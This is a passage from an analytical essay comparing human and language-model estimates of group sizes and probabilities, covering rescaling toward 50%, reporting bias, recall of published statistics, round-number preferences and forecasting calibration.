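Estimates of public opinion can help test this view, because rescaling toward 50% can make a majority look smaller but can't make it look like a minority. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies and what percentage were worried about climate change. They compared the answers with national polls from the same year. All five true figures were 66% or more, and all five average estimates were below 45%.

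The table shows these results alongside some of the British estimates that Furnham and colleagues collected from 616 people in March 2021. The last column shows the estimates that rescaling would produce if people gave equal weight to the true figure and a prior expectation of 50%.

| Question | True share | Average estimate | Rescaling toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Support renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% | 67% |
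| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | 59% |
| Support the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% | 58% |
| Support 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% | 58% |
| Are worried about climate change | 66% | 43% | 58% |
| **Britain** | | | |
| Own their home | 63% | 43% | 57% |
| Claim state benefits | 53% | 29% | 52% |
| Are over 65 and retired | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| Have a registered disability | 18% | 14% | 32% |
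| Have a criminal record | 17% | 15% | 31% |
| Smoke | 14% | 33% | 29% |
| Were born abroad | 14% | 22% | 28% |

Between 79% and 88% of American respondents underestimated support on each question, so a few extreme answers can't explain the error. Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but even Democrats put support below half. Respondents were no more accurate about their own state than about the country.

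The formula would work if people had a lower prior expectation. If they gave the truth a weight of 0.24, as they seemed to in YouGov's 2022 poll, a prior of about 28% would turn 67% support for a carbon tax into an estimate of 37%. But the prior that fitted the YouGov poll was 54%. People would need a separate, much lower prior for climate policies, which would itself be a false belief about how popular those policies are.

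Sparkman and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of where the belief comes from. People who supported the policies less gave lower estimates, perhaps because they assumed that others agreed with them. Errors were also larger among people who lived among conservatives and among those who followed conservative news, after controlling for their own politics. The researchers add that perceptions of public opinion can lag decades behind real changes, particularly when no new law has made the change visible. Something similar may happen with other opinions, since PsyPost reported that Americans also vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion.

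One weakness is that the true figures are themselves survey answers. Sparkman and colleagues argue that because their study described the policies in the same words as the polls, any flattering wording should have raised people's estimates as much as it raised reported support. That addresses the wording, but people may also overstate their own support to look good, and they have no such reason to overstate their neighbours'. Still, polls would have to overstate support for renewable energy on public land by more than 30 points for actual support to be below 50%.

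British respondents put people with criminal records at 15%, close to the true 17%. But they put smokers at 33% and retired people over 65 at 30%, though these groups are about the same size as the first. Criminal records and disability therefore have large negative residual errors, which a simple comparison with the true figures would miss. People may conceal both, or others may not see them, so an explanation based on what people notice is somewhat plausible.

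State benefits and home ownership are less convincing examples, even though people thought both majorities were minorities. The 53% figure for benefits presumably includes state pensions and payments for children, which many respondents may not have had in mind. Home ownership is usually measured as a share of households, and adults who live in a home their parents own would not count themselves as owners. Definitions also matter a lot for another item, where Furnham and colleagues compared an average guess that 20% of British adults "die of cancer" with a true figure of 0.3%, which looks like the share who die of it in a single year.

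The sample is also a problem. Furnham and colleagues describe the participants as predominantly British, but only 71 of the 616 gave "British" as their sole nationality, and most seemed to be citizens of other countries. The participants' errors may partly reflect newcomers' limited knowledge of Britain. The American climate results come from a large representative sample and are much better evidence that people hold wrong beliefs.

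### What happens when people learn the true figure

Kardosh's team also tried telling people the true share, which should change few opinions if people already know it. Participants looked at grids of students from a college programme in which 5% of the faces were Black, and watched a video stating that 5% of the students in another programme were Black. They estimated the share in the grids at 15%. They also rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether each programme should do more to increase diversity. The average rating was 71.1 for the programme in the grids and 74.5 for the one in the video.

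Kardosh and Sklar treat this as evidence that inflated impressions reduce support for diversity. The result favours the view that people hold wrong beliefs, because participants who knew the share was 5% and only distorted it when writing down a number should have judged the two programmes alike. But the difference is only 3.4 points out of 100, and participants also learned about the two programmes in different ways. Looking at a couple of thousand photographs of students may affect people in ways that hearing a percentage doesn't, whatever they think the percentage is.

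Opinions on larger political questions have proved harder to shift, and giving people the true figures barely changed them in YouGov's 2025 experiment. YouGov also examined whether the short note about population figures had changed opinions indirectly, by changing people's estimates. The analysis suggested that for each point by which Democrats' estimates of the transgender population became more accurate, they became 3 percentage points more likely to support transgender people's access to bathrooms. YouGov found no similar sign of an effect among the public as a whole, and an effect that appears in only one party could easily be chance.

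Eminente and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliable statistics corrected people's beliefs about the size of immigrant and minority groups, while positive stories about those groups made attitudes more favourable. If that pattern is typical, people can be wrong about the figures and learn from a correction without changing their politics. The weak effects in YouGov's experiment would then be little evidence of whether its respondents already knew the true figures.

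### How attention and rescaling could combine

Kardosh and Sklar accept that rescaling may inflate estimates of groups that hardly stand out, such as people who live east of the Mississippi. They claim that perception and memory add to the error when people judge groups they can see around them.

Some of the evidence for rescaling also fits the view that people hold wrong beliefs about group sizes. Psychonomic Society's *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* gives the example of people misjudging the proportions of letters in a string. Prejudice can't explain that error, but salience might, because an occasional "a" stands out in a row of "c"s.

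Estimates about washing machines and passports are harder to explain by salience. People underestimate how many households own a washing machine, and salience could cause this only if they kept noticing the households without one. Few people can tell who lacks a washing machine or holds a valid passport, so some general pull toward the middle, or rescaling, probably affects those estimates. The answers about climate policy and the grids with 45% Black faces are hard to explain by rescaling, because they were on the wrong side of 50%.

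Brower and Landy's version of the rescaling formula includes a multiplier for misbelief, so it can represent both causes. Suppose that each Black face in a grid counts as two, and that people then give 70% of the weight to the resulting impression and the rest to a prior expectation of 50%. The formula produces 43% for a true share of 25% and 59% for a true share of 45%, the same as the White participants' averages. For a true share of 5%, it produces 17%, close to the 15% that participants gave in the experiment on college programmes.

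Salience could match these numbers without any rescaling, but only if its strength varied. Each Black face would have to count as 3.3 faces when 5% were Black, 2.3 when 25% were and 1.7 when 45% were. That is possible, since rarer faces should stand out more. But salience doesn't easily explain why people's answers are much more compressed in national polls. The weight on the truth is about 0.7 in this reading of the face experiments, but about 0.24 in YouGov's 2022 poll. Rescaling predicts a difference in that direction, because people should be surer of faces they have just seen than of a country they know mostly secondhand.

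## Why a language model might share the distortion, or escape it

There are three main views about how a language model would estimate the size of a group. The inheritance view is that models learn people's errors from the text people write. The independent shrinkage view is that a model drifts toward typical numbers when it is unsure of a figure, whatever people believe. The recall view is that a capable model retrieves the official statistic and so has nothing to rescale. These views predict different errors, and the same model could fit different views for different groups.

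### Inheritance from human text

Wrong figures enter the training text directly when people post guesses on forums or exaggerate in speeches. This may add little distortion, because people who write down a percentage have often looked it up, and news stories about polls usually give the correct figures alongside the public's guesses.

A model could also pick up the distortion from a broader problem, reporting bias, which is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme measured this gap in about a trillion words of web text in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, but "breathed" appeared only 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often.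 Brown hair appeared only about one and a half times as often as red hair, which is far rarer.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text overrepresents the unusual. Writers leave out what readers already know, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that a man has two. They also write about what interests people, whether or not it is common. Attention favours the unusual in a similar way in Kardosh's account of why minorities stand out.

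But reporting bias doesn't automatically cause compression. In the same text, "was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. A model that estimated lateness from these counts alone would say people are late 94% of the time. The true figure is probably below half, so the estimate would turn a minority into a majority instead of pulling it toward the middle. The counts would produce compression only if the model combined them with better information. Some of that information is also in the text, since a writer who mentions that a tree had no branches implies that trees usually have them.

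Early tests on models used the colours of objects, because everyone knows the right answers. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's colour less often when the object has one typical colour, and proposed that models inherit the resulting gaps. Small models such as GPT-2 made the bias worse, but *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, overcame some of it. Events were harder for models, which may have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones because people write so much about the unlikely ones, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022).

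Larger models and more training data don't help if people almost never write the relevant information down. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, including OpenCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. They estimated that only 1.7% of the captions in one web-scale collection gave a real count of the objects in the picture, since people tend to write "a group of cats" rather than "six cats". The models were poor at counting, and neither more data nor more parameters fixed this by default. Captions from annotators who were told to include such details did help. Census tables and encyclopaedias state the sizes of major social groups outright, so the caption findings apply more closely to groups that nobody has counted.

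The most direct recent evidence for inheritance concerns popularity. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo, a project that publishes its training text, which let the researchers count how often each person, place or thing appeared in it. The models' judgments of popularity followed these counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia, especially when the models compared two items at a time. The effect was strongest in larger models. But the finding may not extend to group proportions, because popularity depends partly on how much people write about something and has no official table, whereas a model can learn the share of Americans who are Muslim from a single reliable sentence.

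If models inherit people's errors, they should make the same errors on the same items. They should overestimate gun ownership and underestimate book reading by more than their general curve predicts, and describe support for a carbon tax as a minority view.

### Shrinkage without human error

A model can also compress its estimates without having learned any mistakes. When the preceding text doesn't settle which figure comes next, training rewards a model for spreading its probability over the plausible ones. Suppose a group's true share is 0.1%, and a model answers "0.1%" with probability 0.8 and "10%" with probability 0.2. Its most likely answer is right, but the average of many answers is about 2.1%, or 21 times the true share. When the true share is near zero, most errors are overestimates, so averaging repeated answers can show compression even when most individual answers are correct.

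The model may also fall back on a typical figure. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked open models for statistics on US counties and listed companies. One of them, Qwen's QwQ-32B, writes out its reasoning before answering. When it was asked what share of mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, were seriously overdue in 2019, its reasoning included a national average of about 1.8% and the suggestion that the county's figure might be a bit higher. This is close to what Landy and colleagues think people do with unfamiliar groups. Few people have any belief about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, so the answer probably didn't come from a popular misconception.

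Confusing several correct numbers can flatten a model's estimates without any human misjudgement. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web search, for US economic growth in each quarter and averaged ten answers. Between 1980 and 2019, the model's estimate rose by only about 0.75 percentage points for each one-point rise in the published figure. (This slope is in percentage points, not log odds, because growth isn't a share of anything.) This was partly because the model blended the first published figure for a quarter with later revisions, even though the question specified which one to give. Crane and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that it mixed in growth from neighbouring quarters.

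### The Bayesian Sampler

An early study of probability judgments found errors in models that looked very human. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 (70 billion and 7 billion parameters) 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England and half concerned politics and society. The models estimated the probability of each event, of both together, of either one, and of one without the other. These answers should fit together. For example, the probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain should equal the probability of rain or cold:

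P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers usually broke this rule in the same direction as people's do, with a total above zero. Totals were close to zero for combinations with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, and were further off with two extra plus signs than with one. Adding roughly the same amount to every answer would produce this pattern, because the additions would cancel only when the signs balanced. The larger model in each family made smaller errors, but none was fully consistent.

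Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, the theory that people judge probabilities from a few remembered or imagined examples. Let θ be the underlying probability, N the number of examples and x the number in which the event happens. The person doesn't just report x/N, since a handful of examples is weak evidence. They start with a prior expectation, which acts like β earlier examples in which the event happened and β in which it didn't. The estimate is then

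(x + β)/(N + 2β)

On average, x equals Nθ, so the mean estimate is

N/(N+2β) · θ + β/(N+2β)

The second term, the constant addition, is 1/12, or about 8.3 percentage points, when N = 10 and β = 1. If the true probabilities are 40% for rain, 30% for cold without rain and 70% for either, the estimates become 41.7%, 33.3% and 66.7%. The first two estimates add up to 75%, about 8.3 points more than the third.

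The formula pulls estimates toward 50% by multiplying the distance between θ and 50% by N/(N+2β). Log-odds rescaling shrinks distances between log odds instead of percentages. The table compares the two, using N = 10 and β = 1 for the Bayesian Sampler, and a weight of 0.5 and a prior of 50% for rescaling.

| True share | Bayesian Sampler | Log-odds rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
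| 0.1% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The two accounts agree at 1% and 50%, so a test to distinguish them would need groups well below 1%, or several between 1% and 50%. With these settings, the Bayesian Sampler never gives an average below 8.3%, however small the group, so it would poorly describe any language model that regularly writes "0.1%" for tiny groups.

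Other processes can also produce this straight line. In an older theory, people have no prior expectation but misread some of the examples they call to mind. If they misread each one with probability d, their average estimate is (1−2d)θ + d, which matches the Bayesian Sampler's when d is 1/12. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish the two theories. Navarro's simulation, in which half of the respondents answer at random, also produces a straight line, but mixing exact answers with random ones makes repeated answers vary most when the truth is near 0% or 100%. When Zhu and Griffiths put each question to the models five times, the answers varied most near 50%, as they do in people and as the Bayesian Sampler predicts.

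Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the resemblance comes from next-word prediction. A model that predicts the next word well behaves as if it were averaging over the processes that could have produced the text so far, weighted by their plausibility. Producing a probability would then mean combining evidence with a prior expectation. They present this as a conjecture, and it relies on several simplifications, one of which they say may not hold for individual tokens. The results also fit the explanation that models inherit the pattern from their training text, which includes many inconsistent human judgments.

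Zhu and Griffiths (2024) followed up with *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, which tried to measure the prior expectation directly. They told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in another 100. They then set the coin's bias to the predicted proportion, simulated 10 more flips and asked again, for 12 rounds. If a model combines what it sees with a prior expectation, its answers should gradually reveal that expectation. After 12 rounds, most of GPT-4's answers were close to 0% or 100%, as people's are in similar experiments.

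Taken at face value, this would leave little room for compression. Expecting most proportions to be extreme corresponds to a β below 1. With β = 0.1 and N = 10, the Bayesian Sampler turns a true proportion of 1% into an estimate of 2%, compared with 9% when β = 1.

But the extreme answers may not be evidence of GPT-4's expectations. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model could produce the same result by simply multiplying by ten, so that 3 heads out of 10 becomes 30 out of 100. The number of heads then changes randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number of heads. GPT-4o mini's final answers depended on the starting point, as the multiplication rule predicts. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% wherever they started, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on low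 proportions. GPT-4o nearly always ended at 100% heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads.

Cui and Yu didn't retest GPT-4, and coins are an imperfect guide to groups, since everyone knows most coins are fair. The differences between models still matter, because if compression comes from a model's own uncertainty, there is no reason for every model to have the same prior expectation, or for any of them to have the value of about 54% that fits YouGov's respondents. Independent shrinkage also predicts that compression will be stronger for obscure groups than for well-documented ones, and that the remaining errors won't match people's.

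### Recall of published figures

For many groups, a model may not need to estimate the share at all. Governments publish the shares of the population that are over 65, foreign-born or unemployed, and newspapers and encyclopaedias repeat them. A model that has learned such a figure can recall it without rescaling it, just as a person can recall the boiling point of water.

Tests on economic data show that models can recall published figures very accurately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose growth estimates were too flat, recalled the quarterly US unemployment rate with a typical error of about 0.1 percentage points in every decade since the 1990s. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) also found that models recalled exact economic and financial values from before the end of their training data. They still did so when told to ignore what happened after a certain date.

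Recall is much worse for statistics that appear less often in text. For the 2010s, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly perfect on unemployment, but its typical error on the growth of industrial production was 2.6 percentage points, although that series is also official and public (and more volatile). Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many US counties, particularly large ones, but its answers for less common statistics clustered on a few values. Similarly, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Embers of autoregression* that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 were all much more accurate on the birthdays of public figures whose names are common in text.

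A model may also contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. Buckmann and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to the models' hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. On less common statistics, the formula was usually more accurate than the models' written answers, and about 50 examples with known values were enough to fit it in most cases. This resembles the claim that people have a better impression of a group than their stated percentage suggests. But Buckmann and colleagues fitted the formula to true values, so it may have estimated a county's statistics by combining scattered information that the model had never combined.

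Letting a model reason at length did not reliably close this gap. QwQ-32B used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model Qwen built it from, but was not consistently more accurate. It did substantially better on the three county statistics that were hardest for the ordinary model. Reasoning may help most when there is no memorized figure to retrieve, though three statistics are weak evidence. All of these models are older than the best ones now in use, which should be able to recall more.

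If a model recalls published figures, the slope of its estimates against the true proportions should be near 1 for documented groups. Its errors should often be real figures that don't fit the question, such as one from an old census or one that uses another definition of the group. Recall helps less with questions such as how many Americans support a carbon tax, because the answer depends on the poll and its wording.

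### Frequent numbers, round numbers and feedback

Some numbers are much more common in text than others, and this can affect a model's answer even when the question has only one right answer. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given a question is proportional to the probability of the question given the answer, multiplied by how common the answer is in general. If the model gave wrong answers no probability at all, the frequency of the correct answer wouldn't matter. When it gives several answers even a small probability, the common ones have an advantage.

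When researchers asked language models to count the words in a list, accuracy often jumped if the correct count was a multiple of 10. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Reasoning reduced such effects but didn't remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 decoded a simple cipher correctly 92% of the time when the hidden message was a very probable sentence and 47% of the time when it was a very improbable one.

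Rounding to multiples of five hardly affects most estimates, but it could greatly distort those for very small groups. Rounding 29% to 30% changes the log odds by 0.05, while replacing 1% with 5%, the smallest multiple of five above zero, changes them by 1.65. A model that preferred multiples of five and avoided 0% and 100% would therefore overestimate tiny groups and underestimate nearly universal ones, while being almost right about everything in between.

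*Benford's Curse* (2025) found that open models, including some from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, favoured small digits, and linked this to the frequency of digits in their training text. Replacing a leading digit with a smaller one lowers the estimate for any group, large or small. This bias could therefore add to the underestimation of majorities, but it would work against the overestimation of minorities.

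Later training can change these habits considerably. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Ansari asked each model for a random whole number in a range and calculated the probability of every answer directly instead of sampling. After tuning, all 15 spread their answers less evenly. When Ansari started the reply with "Answer:", one version of Google's Gemma 3 went from a nearly even spread over the numbers from 1 to 30 to answering 17 essentially every time.

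When asked for a random number, tuned models also almost never chose multiples of 10, while untuned models chose them about as often as other numbers. But in the counting task, models often did best when the answer was a multiple of 10. Language models' pull toward round numbers is therefore probably not fixed, and may depend on what kind of number seems to suit the request. People tend to avoid numbers that look too obvious when asked for a random one, and the models may have learned a similar convention.

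The tuned models also avoided the ends of the range. If they did the same with percentages, they would overestimate the smallest groups. Ansari's result is at most a reason to check whether they do, because there is no reason for a model to favor 1 when asked for a random number, as there is when it is asked what percentage of Americans are Muslim.

Training on feedback about whole answers could make a model's estimates more or less accurate. Graders who check answers against official statistics would reward accurate recall. But human raters who share the public's misperceptions might mark a correct 1% as implausibly low, and the model could inherit the distortion from them. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training against made-up facts may also leave models less likely or less able to make an educated guess. If a model declined to answer about obscure groups, its estimates would look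 less compressed than they are, because the groups with the largest errors would drop out of the data.

### How the predictions differ

The table shows what each view would predict if it were the whole explanation. The last row uses an item on which YouGov respondents' estimates were far from both the true value and their general curve.

| | Inheritance | Independent shrinkage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
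| Well-documented groups | Compressed, as in people | Little compression | Slope near 1 |
| Obscure groups | Compressed, as in people | Strong compression | No clear prediction |
| Residual errors | Match people's | Don't match people's | Outdated or mismatched figures |
| Read a book in the past year (true share 77%, public guess 50%) | Near 50% | Between 77% and the model's prior expectation | About 77% |

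If a model's estimates have a slope similar to people's, the model could have inherited the distortion or shrunk its estimates independently because of its own uncertainty. Greater compression for obscure groups fits both explanations too, since people also know less about those groups. The most useful items for telling the two apart are those where people's errors go beyond a pull toward the middle, such as book reading or climate policy. If a model estimated 40% support for a policy that 66% of Americans support, its own uncertainty would explain the error only if it expected support for policies to be low in general.

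Even if people and a model make the same residual errors, those errors could have more than one source. Heavy news coverage of a group might lead both people who follow the news and a model trained on the same articles to overestimate the group's size, without either copying a wrong figure from the other. The model would still inherit the distortion in a broad sense, because it would come from what people choose to write about. Correcting the false percentages in the training text would therefore not remove it.

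One model could also combine all these processes. It might recall the share of Muslims, fall back on a typical figure for Cambodian Americans and repeat the public's underestimate of support for a carbon tax. A single slope fitted to all its answers would hide those differences, so researchers need to report results for well-documented and obscure groups separately.

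## Whether the percentages models state are pulled toward the middle

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that fits the human compression curve to language models' estimates of group sizes. To do this, researchers would ask models what share of the population belongs to each of many groups, then compare the slope and residual errors with people's. The nearest experiments test other kinds of proportion and probability, or look for one symptom of compressed estimates. A few find a pull toward the middle, but in others the models give more extreme answers than people do, or show no consistent pull. These experiments don't show that models share the public's distortion.

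### Guessing what 100 students would say

When people hear the word "lost" and say the first word that comes to mind, many say "found". Psychologists have counted such answers, so they know roughly what share of people give each one and can ask other people to guess that share. In *Do large language models Dunning-Kruger?*, Buchanan and Maxwell describe the question as how many of 100 college students would have answered with the second word after seeing the first. People's guesses show the familiar pattern of being too high for weak associations and rising too slowly as the associations get stronger.

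Buchanan and Maxwell gave a version of this task to five language models (three variants of BERT, plus RoBERTa and DistilBERT). These designs from 2018 and 2019 fill in missing words, and they never stated a number. Instead, the researchers took the probability each model gave to a word in a sentence about the 100 students and rescaled its logarithm to match the human measures. The scores barely rose, and sometimes fell, as the real association grew stronger, though they were generally higher than people's.

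A slope near zero is a worse failure than ordinary compression. People with compressed guesses still rank strong associations above weak ones, but these models often didn't, which suggests they lacked the knowledge rather than distorted it. The high overall level is less informative because it depends on how the researchers rescaled the probabilities. Also, a word's probability in a sentence isn't an estimate of how many students would say it, so the result is a poor guide to a current chatbot that can write "60 out of 100".

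### Is the man the pilot?

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, collected stated percentages from GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). They told the models that a man and a woman worked for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, and asked for the chance that the man was the pilot. A separate experiment asked the same thing about a doctor and a nurse. The human answers come from a 2019 paper by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji. The table gives approximate averages, and the last row shows how far each average moved between the two questions.

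| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is the doctor | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| The man is the pilot | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Difference in log odds | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The models' estimates about pilots, which Vitali and Banaji call inflated, are higher than people's but probably not higher than the truth. The right answer is higher than the share of pilots who are men, because the other person is known to be a flight attendant, and most flight attendants are women. If nine in ten pilots are men and three in four flight attendants are women, roughly as in the United States, the odds that the man is the pilot are 9 × 3 to 1, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. By that standard, people and both models answered too low, and people were the furthest off. Someone who considered only the pilots would say 90%, which falls between the two models' averages.

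The doctor question works the same way. If 60% of doctors are men and seven in eight nurses are women, the odds are 1.5 × 7, or a probability of 91%, while the share of doctors alone gives 60%. The correct answer therefore rises by about 0.9 in log odds from the doctor question to the pilot question, or by about 1.8 if only the better-paid job counts. People's answers moved by less than half of either figure, as compression predicts. GPT-4o's moved by about 0.9 and Claude's by more than 1.8. Two questions are too few to fit a slope, but these give no sign that the models' answers were as compressed as people's.

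It's harder to say why. Better recall would explain the pilot answers, since it's well known that few pilots are women, but it wouldn't explain why Claude gave a lower figure than people did for doctors. Claude may have ignored the nurse, or its training may have made it cautious about guessing a doctor's sex.

In the hospital version, the models were then told that the man (or, in other conversations, the woman) had recently performed surgery, and they gave a new estimate of the chance that this person was the doctor. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Claude's estimate for nurses was 0% in all 420 conversations, and GPT-4o's was 0% in 99% of them, while only about a third of people gave that answer. If no nurses perform surgery, the person who did must be the doctor, so Bayes' rule gives 100%. GPT-4o's answers averaged about 95% and reached 100%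 only 6% of the time. Claude's averaged 98% or 99% and reached 100% in 63% of cases.

This shortfall looks like a slight pull away from the end of the scale. Poor recall can't explain it, because the models supplied the figures themselves. But the order of the questions mattered a great deal. When Claude had already written that no nurses perform surgery, it answered 100% in all 210 conversations. When the question about nurses came last, its median answer was 95%. So Claude was willing to write 100%, but it hedged when the fact that settled the answer wasn't yet in the conversation.

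The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to Vitali and Banaji's conclusion that the models condemn others for an inference they had just made themselves. After answering the airline questions, the models read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a Person X who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was, people's median ratings were 3 or 4, while GPT-4o's were all 2 and Claude's were all 1. In a related experiment with 30 imaginary cents to share, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who thought the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave them about 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

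The charge is weaker than it sounds, because rating the statement as inaccurate was consistent with the models' own figures. Both models nearly always gave the share of nurses who perform surgery as zero. If that is right, two people who have performed surgery are both doctors, and Person X is wrong. The sex ratio among doctors would matter only if some nurses operated. The lowest possible marks for fairness, however, look more like an automatic response to gender than a calculation.

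A model that treats some true generalisations as offensive might move its estimates of group sizes toward equality when the subject is sex or race, but not when it is something neutral like washing machines. This would look like compression limited to charged topics. Claude's 93% for the male pilot suggests that the effect, if it exists, was not strong in that model.

### Models that avoid the middle

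Newer models tend to rate everyday likelihoods away from the middle of the scale. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 short inferences, such as from "A drought occurred in the region" to "The crops perished". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100. Eight models that reason before answering, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, then rated every item 30 times.

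The models agreed with people about conclusions that people found very likely or very unlikely. They differed on the rest because they seldom gave ratings near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 showed this pattern least, but even it rarely chose values in the very middle. The average human ratings were reliable, correlating at 0.98 with those from 30 new participants who rated a sample of the items.

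A pull toward 50% would have produced the opposite pattern. But nobody knows how often a drought kills the crops, so the experiment can't show whether the models' answers were too extreme or people's were too cautious. Recall can't explain the difference, since there is no official figure to retrieve. The most likely explanation is that the models' answers reflect a different assumption about what a typical answer is, one near the ends of the scale. If the same were true of group sizes, a model with little information about an obscure minority would underestimate its size.

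Kamath, Madathil and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on 30 of the items and found no statistically significant change in any model's median rating. More reasoning therefore may not remove any pull toward the middle. Questions about group sizes may still be different, because a model can often calculate a share from head counts it has memorized, which it can't do for the drought.

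### Where a pull toward the middle does appear

The clearest human-like compression comes from a task about line lengths. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models four tasks from perception research. In two of them the answer is a proportion, either the length of one line relative to another or how far along a line a marker stands. Llama 4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios were pulled toward the middle of the range, as people's are. The curve that fitted them is a weighted average of the true value and a prior expectation, similar to the rescaling formula but in plain units instead of log odds.

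Nobody has false beliefs about these particular lines, so the model can't have learned the errors from text. This is good evidence that shrinkage toward the middle can happen independently of human errors. The shrinkage also decreases as accuracy improves. Ma and colleagues note that when a model reads the lines almost perfectly, its estimates can't shift much toward the middle. The strongest models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did about as well as people or better.

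In these experiments the models could see their own earlier answers, and the lines in each session came from a limited range, so the models could have formed their prior expectation during the conversation. A researcher who asked a model about 40 minorities in a row might pull its estimates toward small numbers, which wouldn't happen if each question were asked in a separate conversation.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found a similar pattern in estimates of public attitudes. It compared models' estimates with surveys of how acceptable people in different societies find 150 everyday scenarios, and the models understated the differences between societies. A model would do this if it used a typical country's ratings when it knew little about the country in question. But these estimates were ratings, not shares of a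 population, and a model could understate differences in ratings while recalling every census figure correctly.

Developers of forecasting systems have also suspected a pull toward 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur et al., 2025) gives an example in which the system lowers a forecast about a swimming record from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The paper's remedy is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds of a forecast by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. This is the reverse of rescaling, and it should improve accuracy if the original forecasts are compressed.

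Pushing a newer model's forecasts away from 50% made them slightly less accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. The adjustment increased the error (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) by 1.7%. If GPT-5.1's forecasts are pulled toward 50% at all, the pull is too small for this correction to help. These forecasts are about events rather than groups, but unlike the drought items, they can be checked against known outcomes.

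Larger models may also pull their estimates toward the middle less. In Zhu and Griffiths's early study of incoherent probabilities, repeated answers from the larger GPT and Llama 2 models showed weaker shrinkage than those from the smaller ones. This fits the idea that better-informed models need to rely less on a typical value. Zhu and Griffiths also point out that answering 50% to every question would break the rules of probability in the same direction as people's answers do. This kind of incoherence can therefore come from ignorance as well as from shrinking a good estimate.

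### A direct test

None of these experiments replaces the obvious one, which would be cheap to run. A researcher would ask models for the shares of a few hundred groups, convert the answers and the true shares to log odds, and fit a straight line:

log(e/(1−e)) = a + γ log(p/(1−p))

Here e is the stated estimate, p the true share and γ the slope. If the rescaling formula holds, the intercept a equals (1−γ) log δ, so dividing a by 1−γ gives the prior expectation in log odds. For example, a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.42 imply a prior of 30%. When the slope is close to 1, 1−γ is close to zero and the implied prior is unreliable.

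Some researchers reverse this kind of regression. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), for example, regresses the outcome on the judgment, so a slope above 1 means that people express less certainty than they should. When answers are noisy, the two slopes are not simple inverses, because random error in the estimates lowers the reversed slope but leaves the slope in the equation above unchanged on average.

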